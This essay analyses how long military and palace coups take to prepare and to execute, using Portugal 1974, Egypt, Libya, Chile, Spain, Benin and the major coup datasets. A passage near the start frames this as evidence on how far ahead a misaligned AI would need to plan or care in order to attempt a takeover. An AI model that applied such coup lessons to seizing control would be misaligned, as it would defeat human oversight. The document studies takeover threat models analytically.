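# Preparation time and execution time in military and palace coups, and the planning horizon of an AI takeover

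## What are the preparation and the execution of a coup, and what is a planning horizon?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove the sitting executive, meaning whoever actually heads the government. The public mostly sees troops at the ministries one night, an announcement on the radio, and a new government by the next evening. But the plotters have usually prepared beforehand, sometimes for months or years, and had every reason to hide it. This preparation is easy to leave out even in hindsight. The Museu do Aljube (2024), a Lisbon museum about the Portuguese dictatorship and its opponents, starts its chronology of the 1974 coup in 1974, and concedes that this omits 1973, when the military conspiracy got going.

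In a military coup, officers or soldiers use units of the armed forces to remove the executive. A palace coup comes from the ruler's own circle, with few or no troops in the streets. In a self-coup, the sitting executive instead acts illegally to keep or enlarge power, for instance by shutting down the legislature.

A revolution involves many people from outside the state and usually aims to change the political or social order as well as the leaders. Mutineers refuse to obey their commanders, often over pay or conditions, and may have no wish to govern. A civil war is sustained fighting between organised armed sides, and a coup that neither side wins quickly can turn into one. In practice, these categories overlap. For example, the Portuguese call the military coup of 25 April 1974 a revolution, and a revolutionary period did follow it.

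### Five points on the clock

Timing a coup requires some agreement about which moments to time. Five are enough:

1. The first agreement to plot, when at least two people agree to try to bring the government down.
2. The choice of a date.
3. The first overt act, a move against the government that the plotters can no longer pass off as something else.
4. The settling of the outcome, when it becomes clear who controls the government.
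5. Seven days in control, the mark at which the best-known coup datasets count an attempt as a success.

Preparation is the time from the first agreement to the first overt act, and it includes the choice of a date. Execution is the time from the first overt act until the outcome is clear. Consolidation follows, in which the new rulers secure their hold on power. The seven-day mark falls within consolidation and is only a convention. Some plots never reach an overt act and so have only a preparation.

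### Portugal, 1973 to 1974

Portugal is a good test case because the winners kept their papers and have talked about the coup for fifty years. In 1973 the dictatorship was more than four decades old, and its army had spent over ten years fighting independence movements in Africa. The army was short of officers, so in July the government decreed that conscripted officers could join the permanent corps after a shortened course. The career captains, who had spent four years at the military academy, resented this. On 9 September, 136 captains and junior officers met on a farm near Alcáçovas, in the south, and signed a petition to the head of government, Marcello Caetano. Carvalho, Lourenço and Rezola (2024), in *A primeira reunião do Movimento dos Capitães*, treat that meeting as the start of the Captains' Movement, which later became the Armed Forces Movement.

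Almost six months later, on 5 March 1974, about 200 officers met in an architect's studio in Cascais, outside Lisbon, and decided to overthrow the regime by force. *A reunião de Cascais, 5 de março de 1974* (Carreiras, Lourenço and Rezola, 2024) describes this as the meeting at which the coup became irreversible. Supporters of General António de Spínola acted early, on 16 March, and failed. Their sortie was outside the control of the movement's coordinating committee, so it makes more sense to time it separately than to count it as the first move of the April coup.

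On 24 March, Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, the operation's planner, whom the Portuguese usually call Otelo, told a meeting of officers that it had to happen in the week of 22 to 26 April. According to Notícias ao Minuto's *25th of April. The odds of the coup and why the 25th*, he chose those days because barracks emptied at weekends and he feared that the political police, after rounding up leftists ahead of May Day, would turn to the officers in prison since 16 March. He spent three weeks writing the operational plan, which filled 26 sheets of paper. The University of Coimbra's *The Plan That Changed Everything* dates it to 15 April.

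At 22:55 on 24 April a Lisbon radio station played "E Depois do Adeus" as the first signal to the rebel units, and a second song at 00:20 confirmed it. By about 3:00 rebel troops were in the state television studios. At 3:16 the army minister was still assuring the defence minister that all was quiet, and Caetano knew nothing until around 5:00, when the head of the political police woke him with a phone call. He took refuge in a National Guard barracks, where rebel troops surrounded him. Pimentel (2024), in *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS*, puts the surrender at 18:00 and the length of the operation at 19 hours; Museu do Aljube's *April 25, 1974* gives the same hour for the handover of power to Spínola.

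The preparation lasted 227 days, or 5,448 hours, from 9 September to the evening of 24 April. The execution lasted 19 hours and 5 minutes, from 22:55 to 18:00 the next day. By these figures, the preparation took about 285 times as long as the execution, or nearly twelve days for each hour of the coup.

The exact start and end of the execution are debatable, though the choice does not change the figure much. Only the conspirators could recognise the song at 22:55 as a signal, so the first ordinarily overt act came at about 3:00. Caetano agreed to surrender at about 16:30 but did not leave the barracks until around 19:35. The political police held out in their headquarters until the next morning, after firing on a crowd and killing four people. Defensible estimates of the execution time therefore range from thirteen and a half hours (3:00 to 16:30) to thirty-four (from the song to the entry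 of rebel officers into the police headquarters at about 9:00 on 26 April).

The end of consolidation is much harder to date. The new rulers passed the seven-day mark on 2 May 1974, but by the convention that the Museu do Aljube cites, the process ended only in 1982, when a constitutional revision abolished the Council of the Revolution.

### When did the plot begin?

The worst uncertainty is at the start. Captain Vasco Lourenço, who ran the movement's operations and liaison for most of the conspiracy, was already writing about it in September 1974, in an article that Carvalho and colleagues reprint. Senior members of the movement, he noted, gave different answers to the question of when it had begun, and each answer had something going for it. The ratio depends heavily on which one counts:

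| Starting point | Date | Days to 24 April 1974 | Preparation divided by execution (19 h 5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shared grievance | 1 June 1973 | 327 | about 410 |
| First large meeting | 9 September 1973 | 227 | about 285 |
| Two leaders confide in each other | 12 November 1973 | 163 | about 205 |
| First open proposal of a coup | 24 November 1973 | 151 | about 190 |
| First firm decision | 5 March 1974 | 50 | about 63 |

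The June date refers to a congress of war veterans in Porto, which supporters of the colonial war had organised and which the army minister barred serving officers from attending. More than 400 officers signed a protest, which was against the rules, and the government did nothing. In a 2014 interview that História Dentro reproduces, Lourenço calls this the "pre-conspiracy" and says that the lack of reprisals showed the officers how weak the regime was. *O MFA nas colónias* goes further and treats the congress as the main cause of the whole movement. That may well be right, but officers who sign a protest about a congress have not agreed to overthrow the government, and if we counted preparation time from the first grievances, we could choose almost any start date.

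The September meeting at Alcáçovas, where the officers agreed on a petition, has a similar problem. Lourenço recalled that most of them came because of the decrees and some because their friends were going. A few, himself included, saw the decrees as a means to something larger, but nobody could yet tell who they were. *O Movimento dos Capitães em Moçambique* (1994) argues for this kind of reason that the captains' professional protest and the later Armed Forces Movement were historically distinct, even though one grew into the other.

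The "first agreement to plot", read literally, may be a conversation that Lourenço and Otelo had while changing a flat tyre. They were driving home at two in the morning after a long committee meeting in Aveiras de Cima, which Pimentel dates to 12 November. Lourenço said that petitions would get them nowhere and that they needed a military coup. Otelo was astonished to find that they agreed. The story comes from one of the two men, four decades later, so its date deserves less trust than the others in the table. It does show that an agreement to plot can leave very little evidence for historians.

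Lieutenant Colonel Luís Banazol made the first open proposal later that month, when he urged 45 officers at São Pedro do Estoril to stage a coup. A week later, at Óbidos, the movement rejected the idea. Pimentel reports 173 votes for continuing by legal means and 11 for a coup. Daniel, Lourenço and Rezola (2024) write in *A reunião de Óbidos, 1 de dezembro de 1973* that the coup option had numerous supporters, which is hard to reconcile with 11 votes, but they agree that it lost and that a smaller meeting rejected it again on 5 December. By the Cascais meeting in March, opinion had changed so much that Lourenço could not remember a single speaker questioning the use of force. The officers there argued about the political programme and which generals should take over.

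So 5 March fits the definition best, at least for the movement as a whole, but the fifty days from then to the coup are surely too short a measure of the preparation it needed. The captains had already built their committees and a network of contacts between units, largely in order to petition. Lourenço gives some evidence that this earlier work mattered. The movement coped when the government transferred him to the Azores just after the Cascais meeting, but he thought that a transfer in January would have put the whole process well behind. For Portugal it seems best to keep both figures: about seven and a half months of organising in total, and the last seven weeks of that, when a coup was the settled aim.

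Preparation took much longer than execution under any of these choices. With fifty days of preparation and the longest execution time, preparation was still 35 times as long. The ratio is largest, about 580, if preparation began in June 1973 and the shortest execution time is used.

### Three horizons

Most of the men at Alcáçovas did not foresee the coup that would later depend on their work. How long a coup takes to prepare is therefore different from how far ahead anyone looks while preparing it, and the difference matters for an argument about artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI is an AI system whose aims conflict with those of the people who built or use it. In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems seize decisive control over human affairs. Whether a misaligned AI would attempt a takeover depends partly on how far ahead it looks, a phrase that can mean at least three things.

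The goal horizon is how far into the future outcomes still matter to an agent's choices. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent must foresee and order its own steps for a plan to work. The task horizon measures an AI system's competence by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

A beginner plants a hardy apple tree for its apples, which will come in about five years, so her goal horizon is at least five years. Her planning horizon is a few weeks, because she only has to buy the tree, dig the hole and drive in a stake before the ground freezes, and after that the tree grows without her. If she succeeds at 80 per cent of garden jobs that take a professional an hour, and does worse at longer ones, her task horizon is one hour at an 80 per cent success rate, however long she herself spends on the job. She could become a much better gardener,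 and so lengthen her task horizon, without caring any more about the distant future.

The execution and the preparation of a coup suggest two different planning horizons for an AI takeover. If the execution is what counts, an AI that cares only about the next day or two might already have reason to try. If the preparation is what counts, the AI would have to care about outcomes months or years away, and perhaps plan that far ahead as well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists a long enough concern for the future among the conditions under which an AI would have reason to seek power, so whether an AI meets that condition depends on what "long enough" means. Which phase determines how far ahead a misaligned AI must plan, or care, in order to try to seize power?

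The strategist Edward Luttwak, in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), treats the coup as the technical problem of using one small part of the state to displace the people who control the rest. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a military coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice is to do what most of the others will do.

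## What do coup datasets record about the two phases?

Political scientists have compiled lists of several hundred coups besides Portugal's since the Second World War, but the lists do not record how long each one took to prepare or carry out. They give a date and an outcome for each event, and almost nothing else about time. Two of the four best-known lists also include plots that were never carried out, which gives a rough idea of how often a coup ends during its preparation.

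### What each list counts

Most later researchers build on the work of Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) merged fourteen earlier lists and checked the doubtful entries against news reports. They kept the 457 attempts that met the definition of a coup given earlier and, using the seven-day mark, classed 227 as successes. They left out plots and rumours because large news organisations often ignore them and governments have an incentive to invent them. They dropped 167 candidate events for lack of any open challenge to the executive, and most of these were plots or rumours.

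Colpus, a newer dataset, also leaves out plots. Chin, Carter and Wright designed it to separate coups that only replace the leader from coups that change the group in power (*The Varieties of Coups D'état*, 2021). It grew out of data that Carter and Wright had assembled with Deniz Aksoy. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) gives the coding rules for that project. For an event to count as a coup, a public source must report either a movement of troops or weapons against the leader or an announcement by the plotters that the leader has fallen, and at least one perpetrator must be serving in the military or security forces. These rules would exclude a palace coup by civilians alone.

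The other two lists do include plots. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019), compiled for the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation, sorts events into successful coups, failed attempts, plots and alleged plots. It counts a coup as successful only if a new executive exercises authority for at least a month. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is the largest list. It contains realised coups, failed attempts and conspiracies, meaning plots discovered and stopped at the planning stage. It also includes self-coups and popular revolts, which Powell and Thyne exclude.

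### One date per event

| Dataset | Plots | Time variables |
|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Excluded | Year, month and day of the attempt |
| Colpus | Excluded | One calendar date, in the data it grew out of |
| Marshall and Marshall | Included, as plots and alleged plots | Month, beginning day and year |
| Cline Center | Included, as conspiracies | Year, month and day of the event |

Powell and Thyne's codebook lists seven variables for the finished dataset: two for the country, three for the date, one for the outcome and one for the source. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes 22 variables, eight of them about what happened to the deposed leader, but only the year, month and day concern time. The Cline Center's notes on later releases mention new events and corrected codings, but no new measure of time. Marshall and Marshall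 specify the "beginning day" of an event, but no end day.

None of these three datasets records the end of a coup or the date plotting began. Chin and colleagues describe what is new in Colpus as information about the coup-makers' identities, goals and relationship to the regime, none of which concerns timing.

Coup datasets omit three of the five points on the timeline: the first agreement, the choice of a date and the settling of the outcome. The date of an attempt roughly marks the first overt act, and the code for success shows whether the new rulers lasted a week (or a month, for Marshall and Marshall). The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, for example, gives the Portuguese coup a single line in a table, with the date 25 April 1974 and the name of Marcelo Caetano. The first radio signal went out on the evening of the 24th, so even the recorded start is slightly late.

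The seven-day rule tests whether coup leaders stay in power and does not measure execution time. When soldiers attempted a coup in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell added the event to the dataset the same day and promised to code the outcome within a week. Officers who took power in three hours and officers who needed three days would get the same code if both were still in power a week later. The 1991 Soviet coup, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

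A coup's date sometimes depends on where a researcher thinks one event ends and the next begins. In Congo-Brazzaville in 1968, the army removed the president on 3 August and reinstated him a day later. An officer then set up a rival ruling council, fighting broke out at the end of the month, and on 4 September the officer announced the president's resignation. Powell and Thyne record two coups, on 3 and 30 August. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists one, dated 4 September. Powell and Thyne thus count two short coups within four weeks, while the appendix counts a single coup, whose execution arguably took a month.

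### How many plots end before the first overt act?

The current version of the Cline Center's dataset, 2.2.2, covers 1945 to early 2026. It records 1,161 events, of which 472 are realised coups, 408 are failed attempts and 281 are conspiracies. The conspiracies, about 24 per cent of the total, ended before any overt act. Of the other 880 events, about 54 per cent succeeded.

The success rate looks fairly solid, since Powell and Thyne's stricter definition gives almost the same rate, just under 50 per cent. The totals differ much more. Singh's own dataset has 471 attempts. The Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* reports that the Systemic Peace list had only 225 successful coups by the time of the one in Zimbabwe, less than half the Cline Center's figure. Marshall and Marshall exclude self-coups, popular uprisings and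 rebel victories, and their one-month rule removes the shortest-lived governments.

The 24 per cent figure for conspiracies is much less reliable, because it rises with the effort researchers put into finding them. An earlier version of the Cline Center's dataset, which ran to 2023, had 1,000 events, of which 205, or 20.5 per cent, were conspiracies. The centre's staff then reviewed Colpus and the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and added those that met the centre's own definition, along with each year's new events. The total rose by 161, with conspiracies accounting for 76 of the increase and realised coups for only 29. Successful coups are hard to miss, so a second search turns up mostly failures and plots.

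Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list includes all successful coups, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots. They also separate plots that officials reported as thwarted from alleged plots, where the legal proceedings tend to be less formal and the authorities often use the accusation to justify repression. Chin (2020) reports in *When Are Coups Fake News?* that the alleged plots on their list slightly outnumber the "real" ones. The Cline Center does not make this distinction among its 281 conspiracies. It requires two sources for every event, which gives some protection against false accusations, but two newspapers can easily repeat the same government's claim.

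The best evidence on how many plots are missing from coup datasets comes from the Middle East. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, examined Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968. They built a list from newspapers in Arabic and English, memoirs, regional scholarship and declassified British and American files, without consulting the existing datasets, which most researchers use as a starting point. They found 40 plots and rumours. The Cline Center's dataset and the Systemic Peace list each had six for the same countries and years.

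News coverage explains most of the gap. The standard datasets rely heavily on *The New York Times* and *Keesing's Record of World Events*, a digest of international news. All thirteen successful coups in the three countries appeared in at least one of these, but only 15 of the 40 plots and rumours did. Every plot on the Cline Center's or the Systemic Peace list had appeared in the *Times* or *Keesing's*. The standard datasets record two or three coup plots in Syria in the 1950s, while Ben Hammou and colleagues found at least twelve, five of them in 1950 alone.

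By their count, 40 of the 62 events in the three countries, or 65 per cent, never reached an overt act. In the Cline Center's data for the same places and years, the share is about a quarter, close to its worldwide share of 24 per cent. Three non-democratic countries in one region cannot represent the world, and some of the 40 events are only rumours. Still, the difference is so large that the worldwide figure is probably a considerable underestimate, and most coup plots may well end during preparation.

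Powell and Thyne checked for this kind of bias in 2011. They reasoned that if the Western press neglected some regions, the events they could not verify would cluster there, and they found no statistically significant clustering. Ben Hammou and colleagues, who include Powell, explain that this was a weak test. The fourteen older lists drew on much the same news sources, so an event those sources missed would usually not have been on any list.

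### Which plots leave a trace

Even if one of these datasets recorded preparation time, the average would be hard to interpret, because known plots are not a representative sample of all plots.

The most obvious gap is plots that the participants dropped and nobody discovered. The Cline Center's definition excludes these even when they later come to light, because it requires that somebody disrupted the plot. A few officers who discuss a coup for a fortnight and then drop the idea will usually leave no evidence. Such plots are presumably short, so leaving them out makes the typical plot look longer than it was. But it may also make the time needed to prepare a coup look shorter than it is, because some groups will have given up when their preparations took too long, and the groups that went ahead would then be the quick ones.

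The record also includes invented plots, which had no preparation at all. In 1972 the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos fabricated an assassination attempt on his defence minister as a pretext for martial law. Turkish courts convicted more than 300 officers over the alleged Sledgehammer plot, and many observers thought the case was meant to weaken the army. Chin reports that Colpus excludes 27 events over credible concerns that they were staged, and keeps another 14 although at least one group denied that any attempt had taken place. Prosecutors can choose how long an invented plot supposedly lasted. A government that wants to imprison hundreds of people has to allege a large conspiracy, and a large conspiracy is more believable if it lasted a long time, so fabrication probably raises estimates of preparation time. It also inflates the share of events that seem to have ended before an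 overt act, which offsets some of the undercount in the Middle Eastern comparison.

The longer a plot goes on, the more chances informers and careless talkers have to give it away, so the plots that survive to an overt act will tend to be faster than the ones governments discover. Coups that took place have by far the best histories, so a sample of them will understate how long plotters in general expected to take. Averaging in the discovered plots would not correct for this, because discovery cuts them short. A plot that was meant to run for a year but was discovered in the third month would be recorded as lasting three months. Ben Hammou and colleagues date a plot by its discovery, but point out that it may have existed for many months, and often years, by then. Their date therefore shows when preparation ended, but not how long it lasted.

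Finally, the people who know most about a successful plot are the winners, and they have reputations to protect. An officer who can trace the movement back to one of his own conversations can claim to have founded it, so he has a reason to prefer an early date. The Portuguese coup, with five possible starting dates, shows how much choice he may have. Others have reasons to hide the planning. Officers who say that a sudden emergency forced them to act would rather not mention a year of plotting, and a defendant after a failed coup has a strong motive to call it spontaneous. Winners who write memoirs, though, are probably tempted to start the story too early.

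Outside events can sometimes help check a memoir's account of when a plot began. The Jordanian colonel Ali Abu Nuwar later described how he and a group of nationalist officers had plotted to fetch Prince Talal from Switzerland and put him on the throne. The plot responded to the succession struggle that followed King Abdullah's assassination in July 1951, and it was under way by September, so that particular plan can hardly have been more than about two months old at that point.

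### From datasets to case histories

The datasets show how many coups there were, where and in which years they happened, and that roughly half of overt attempts succeed. To find out how long each phase lasted, researchers have to read the history of each case, and execution is much easier to time this way than preparation.

The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* dates a failed coup in Haiti to 24 April 1970. According to the accompanying narrative, three coast guard ships shelled the presidential palace on that day and the next, failed to set off a wider rebellion, and sailed for the American base at Guantánamo on the 26th. The execution therefore took about two days. The narrative's only evidence about the preparation is a White House assessment that the commander, Colonel Octave Cayard, had been involved the previous summer in contingency planning to take over the government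 while the dictator François Duvalier was incapacitated by a heart attack. If that was part of the same plot, the preparation lasted at least seven or eight months, but if Cayard was only planning for Duvalier's incapacity, he may have decided on a coup a few days before the shelling. A historian would need letters, trial records or the crews' testimony to tell which.

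## How long did each phase take in well-documented military coups?

Few coups are documented well enough to time both phases. Egypt in 1952, Libya in 1969, Chile in 1973 and Spain in 1981 are among the best documented, because conspirators wrote memoirs and gave interviews, a Spanish military court tried the failed plotters, and a US Senate committee reviewed American intelligence files on Chile. Benin, where soldiers tried to overthrow the president in December 2025, is harder to time. The government published an account of the day almost at once, but the investigation into the plot is still open.

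The coups succeeded in Egypt, Libya and Chile and failed in Spain and Benin. At least one key moment in each case is open to dispute, so most of the durations below are ranges.

### Egypt and Libya

Gamal Abdel Nasser and a few fellow officers formed the first cell of the Egyptian Free Officers in July or September 1949, depending on the account. Their army had just lost a war against Israel, and they blamed King Farouk and the politicians around him. Anwar Sadat, another member, traced the organisation to a secret group of young officers that he had set up in 1939, in a memoir he published as president. That would make Sadat the founder instead of Nasser, which is a reason to be careful with his account.

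The Free Officers spent almost three years recruiting and circulating leaflets. Several members later said that Nasser had not expected them to be ready until 1954 or 1955. On 16 July 1952, King Farouk dissolved the elected board of the Officers' Club in Cairo, after the Free Officers' candidates had beaten his own. The leaders then planned the coup for early August. On about 20 July, they heard that Farouk was going to appoint an enemy of theirs as war minister and that the palace knew some of their names. They brought the coup forward to the following night, then postponed it by a day because they were not ready.

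Lieutenant Colonel Youssef Seddik misunderstood the timetable and set off an hour early, at 23:00 or midnight on 22 July. This was lucky, because the army's senior commanders had learned of the plot and were meeting at headquarters to stop it, and Seddik captured the building with them inside. Sadat announced the coup on the radio at about 7:30 the next morning. By then the officers controlled the army and the capital, which puts the execution time at about eight hours. But Farouk was in Alexandria and still king until 26 July, when he abdicated and sailed into exile. Counting to his departure gives about 90 hours. Eight hours is probably the better figure, because after that first morning the king had very few soldiers left who would fight for him.

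Muammar Gaddafi and other cadets at the military academy in Benghazi founded the Libyan equivalent, the Free Unionist Officers, in 1964. Gaddafi often traced its origins to a secret group at his secondary school in 1959. By their own accounts, the conspirators first planned to act on 12 March 1969 but called it off because the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum was giving a concert in Benghazi that night. They abandoned a second date later in March. They acted on 1 September, while King Idris was abroad for medical treatment and before some of them had to leave for training in Britain. It is not clear when they chose that date.

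According to the US Library of Congress's country study of Libya, about seventy officers and soldiers launched the coup in Benghazi and completed the takeover within two hours, but the army needed a few days to establish firm control in Tripoli and elsewhere. If "a few" means three, the execution took between 2 and 72 hours. The lower end again looks more plausible, since nobody died and the king's heir soon gave up his claim to the throne.

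### The age of a network and the planning for a date

Egypt's Free Officers had existed for about three years before their coup on the night of 22 July 1952, and their Libyan imitators for about five before theirs on the morning of 1 September 1969. Neither group spent those years planning the operation itself, although the two coups are the usual examples of ones that took years to prepare. In Egypt the leaders worked towards a definite date for six days at most, and towards the actual date for two.

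How long a network existed and how long it spent planning for a date are different quantities, and a history that reports only one can make the same coup look either very slow or very hasty. Counting from the first agreement to plot does not entirely settle which is right, because it depends on what the founders agreed to do. By Gaddafi's account, his group wanted to overthrow the monarchy from the beginning, and he went to the military academy for that purpose. If so, all five years count, but this is also the version that makes him look most far-sighted, and he could promote it during his 42 years in power. The Egyptian case is less clear. An officer who joined Nasser in 1950 knew that the group was illegal and hostile to the palace, but he might reasonably have thought that its purpose was to distribute leaflets.

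In Egypt, as in Portugal, the length of the preparation is a poor guide to how far ahead the plotters planned. When Nasser thought in terms of 1954 or 1955, he was looking further ahead than he needed to. His final plan covered only a few days, and he made it in response to news he could not have foreseen in 1949.

### Chile

Officers had plotted against Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president, since before he took office. In October 1970 a group around the retired general Roberto Viaux tried to stop him from becoming president, and kidnappers killed the army's commander-in-chief, René Schneider. Viaux went to prison and other officers led the 1973 coup, so it makes sense to treat the 1970 attempt as a separate plot.

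The best official evidence on what came next is *Covert Action in Chile, 1963–1973*, published in 1975 by the US Senate committee on intelligence activities (the Church Committee). It reports that in October 1971 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) noticed a group capable of mounting a successful coup, and had penetrated it by January 1972. It also reports that the agency received intelligence throughout July, August and September 1973 on the planning of the group that carried out the coup. It is hard to say how much of the first group was part of the second.

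Mid-1973 is the safer starting point for the preparation of the Chilean coup. On 29 June a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, and loyal troops defeated it within hours. Senior officers of the army, navy and air force then began meeting to discuss what to do about the government, which gives a preparation time of about ten weeks. If the group of October 1971 was an earlier stage of the same conspiracy, the preparation took up to 711 days.

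General Augusto Pinochet, who became army commander in late August 1973, later claimed to have begun planning the coup in 1972. Several of his fellow conspirators recalled that he committed himself only on Sunday 9 September 1973, when Admiral José Toribio Merino sent him and the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, a handwritten note asking them to agree to act on the 11th. Both signed. Pinochet had good reason to prefer the earlier date, since the later one meant admitting that he had joined at the last moment. The plot itself began before Merino's note. The navy had been ready to move for some time, and the note was meant to ensure that the army joined it.

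The navy seized the port of Valparaíso at about 6:00 on 11 September, roughly a day and a half after the commanders agreed on the date. Air force jets bombed the palace around noon. Allende killed himself at about 14:00, and soldiers took the palace before 15:00. The execution phase took between eight and nine hours. This is the narrowest range of the five, mainly because the president stayed in one place and the soldiers went to him.

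### Spain

Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, had planned another coup before the one that made him famous. On 11 November 1978 he met other officers at the Galaxia café in Madrid to discuss stopping the transition to democracy. They meant to act on 17 November, while King Juan Carlos was in South America. Two of the officers who heard the plan reported it, and the authorities arrested Tejero. A court martial gave him a short sentence, and he later resumed plotting.

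According to evidence from the later trial, the 1981 attempt originated in July 1980, when Tejero contacted an aide to Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch, commander of the military region around Valencia. On 18 January 1981 Milans, Tejero and others met in a Madrid flat to discuss the operation. The plausible range for preparation time is from 36 days, counting from the January meeting, to 237 days, if the July contact came at the very start of the month. This excludes the 1978 café plot, 835 days before the attempt, because the authorities had broken it up. General Alfonso Armada, whom the court also convicted as a leader, always denied being part of the plot.

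The plotters needed the whole government in one room, and a second parliamentary vote gave them that opportunity. On 20 February, Leopoldo Calvo Sotelo failed to win the absolute majority he needed to become prime minister in the first round, so the deputies had to vote again on the 23rd. The plotters may have guessed this would happen, but they can hardly have been sure of the date more than three days beforehand.

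At 18:23 on 23 February Tejero and about 200 civil guards burst into the chamber while the deputies were voting. Milans put tanks on the streets of Valencia. Around midnight Armada arrived at the parliament with a proposal for a multi-party government under his own leadership. Tejero did not want such a government and turned him away. Despite months of preparation, the leaders had evidently not agreed on what the coup was for.

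At 1:14 the king appeared on television in uniform and told the country that he would not tolerate the coup. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered at about noon. The execution took about seven hours if it ended with the broadcast and about eighteen if it ended with the surrender. The broadcast is the better endpoint under the definition used here, because although Tejero still held several hundred hostages afterward, he no longer had any realistic chance of controlling the government.

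### Benin

On the morning of 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on Beninese state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. The Council of Ministers issued its account the next day, which Salifu (2025) reprints in *REVEALED*. According to the Council, the mutineers began at about 2:00 at the home of General Bertin Bada, the head of the president's military cabinet. He escaped, but they fatally wounded his wife. The high command asked the Togbin base in Cotonou for help, without realising that the attackers had come from there. When the base was slow to respond, the command sent a colonel to hurry it up, and the mutineers took him hostage. They later captured the army's chief of staff.

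At about 5:00 (7:15 in another account) they attacked the president's residence, but the Republican Guard was waiting and drove them off. So the attempt to seize the president had already failed when they reached the television station and announced its success. Loyal troops pushed them out of the station and surrounded Togbin, and Nigerian aircraft disabled some of the attackers' armoured vehicles at the end of the day. The two senior officers were free again early on 8 December.

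The best single end point for the execution phase is probably late afternoon or evening, when the mutineers lost Togbin. The interior minister declared the coup defeated shortly after 11:00, about nine hours after the first attack, and AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025) also reports that the army foiled it within hours. But governments have good reason to announce victory early during a coup, and these mutineers still had a base, armour and hostages. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) says only that loyal forces regained control the same day. Counting until the hostages were released would extend the execution phase to about 24 hours.

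The length of the preparation is unknown. RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025) notes that Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, the alleged leader, took command of the National Guard's Special Forces Group in January 2025. The post would be useful for a coup, but he could have decided to attempt one before or after he took it. The mutineers complained on television about insecurity in the north, an old grievance, and the exclusion of opposition candidates from the coming elections, a recent one. Plotters can add a new complaint to an old plan, so these grievances do not establish when the plot began.

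It is hard to infer from the number of participants how long the plotters in Benin prepared. Benin Web TV's *Failed coup attempt in Benin* quotes the government's spokesman as estimating that 100 to 200 soldiers took part, and presents the attack as a large, organised operation. If the leaders had to recruit that many people one by one, they must have started well in advance. But Talon told reporters that the leaders had used young soldiers in training at Togbin and that no significant part of the army had joined them. The trainees may have just followed an officer's orders that night, in which case the conspiracy could have been a dozen people who had been talking for a few weeks.

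A trial may eventually narrow this down. A year after the attempt, allAfrica's *Bénin* (2026) reported that the authorities had arrested about 80 people but executed none of the roughly twenty warrants they had issued, and that Tigri was still on the run.

### The durations compared

The table compares the five coups. Where the start of preparation is known only to the month or year, the range allows for any day within it. The ratios range from the shortest preparation divided by the longest execution to the longest preparation divided by the shortest execution.

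| Coup | Preparation from the earliest plotting | Preparation from the choice of a date | Execution | Ratio from the earliest plotting | Ratio from the choice of a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt 1952 (succeeded) | 1,026–1,117 days | 2–6 days | 8–90 hours | 270–3,400 | 0.5–18 |
| Libya 1969 (succeeded) | 1,705–2,070 days | At least 173 days, counting abandoned dates | 2–72 hours | 570–25,000 | At least 58 |
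| Chile 1973 (succeeded) | 70–711 days | About 1.5 days | 8–9 hours | 190–2,100 | About 4 |
| Spain 1981 (failed) | 36–237 days | About 3 days | 7–18 hours | 48–810 | 4–10 |
| Benin 2025 (failed) | Unknown | Unknown | 9–24 hours | Unknown | Unknown |

Counted from the earliest plotting, the ratio of preparation time to execution time runs from 48 to 25,000, so wide a spread that any average is close to meaningless. Much of the spread comes from the execution, even though it is the easier phase to time. In Libya, moving the start of the plot from January to December 1964 changes the ratio by about a fifth, while moving the end of the coup from the second hour to the third day changes it by a factor of 36. The ratio is very sensitive to execution time when that time is short, so a ratio of several thousand mostly reflects the choice of an early end point.

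The execution times are much more consistent. All five coups took less than ten hours on the shortest interpretation and less than four days on the longest. Portugal's nineteen hours fall within this range.

Preparation looks much shorter when measured from the choice of a date. The Egyptian, Chilean and Spanish plotters all acted within a week of choosing one. If the Egyptian coup ended only when Farouk sailed away, it lasted longer than the two days between the decision to bring it forward and Seddik's early start. Libya looks like an exception only because its preparation is measured from a date in March that the conspirators abandoned. They may have chosen 1 September only a few weeks or days ahead.

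### Did the failures take longer?

On the shortest reading of each timeline, the two failed attempts look slightly slower. They took seven and nine hours, while the three successes took two, eight and eight, a difference too small to draw any conclusion from. On the longest reading the successes took longer, because the king of Egypt was slow to leave and the Libyan officers needed a few days to reach the rest of the country.

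Failed coups also tend to end differently from successful ones, which affects how long they appear to last. In Spain and Benin, some rebels held out with hostages after they had lost their chance of governing, so counting until the last surrender gives a longer execution time. Successful coups also have holdouts, such as the Portuguese political police, but they are easier to ignore once a new government is giving orders on the radio. Comparing the two groups requires the same rule for deciding when a coup ended, and published accounts generally don't apply one.

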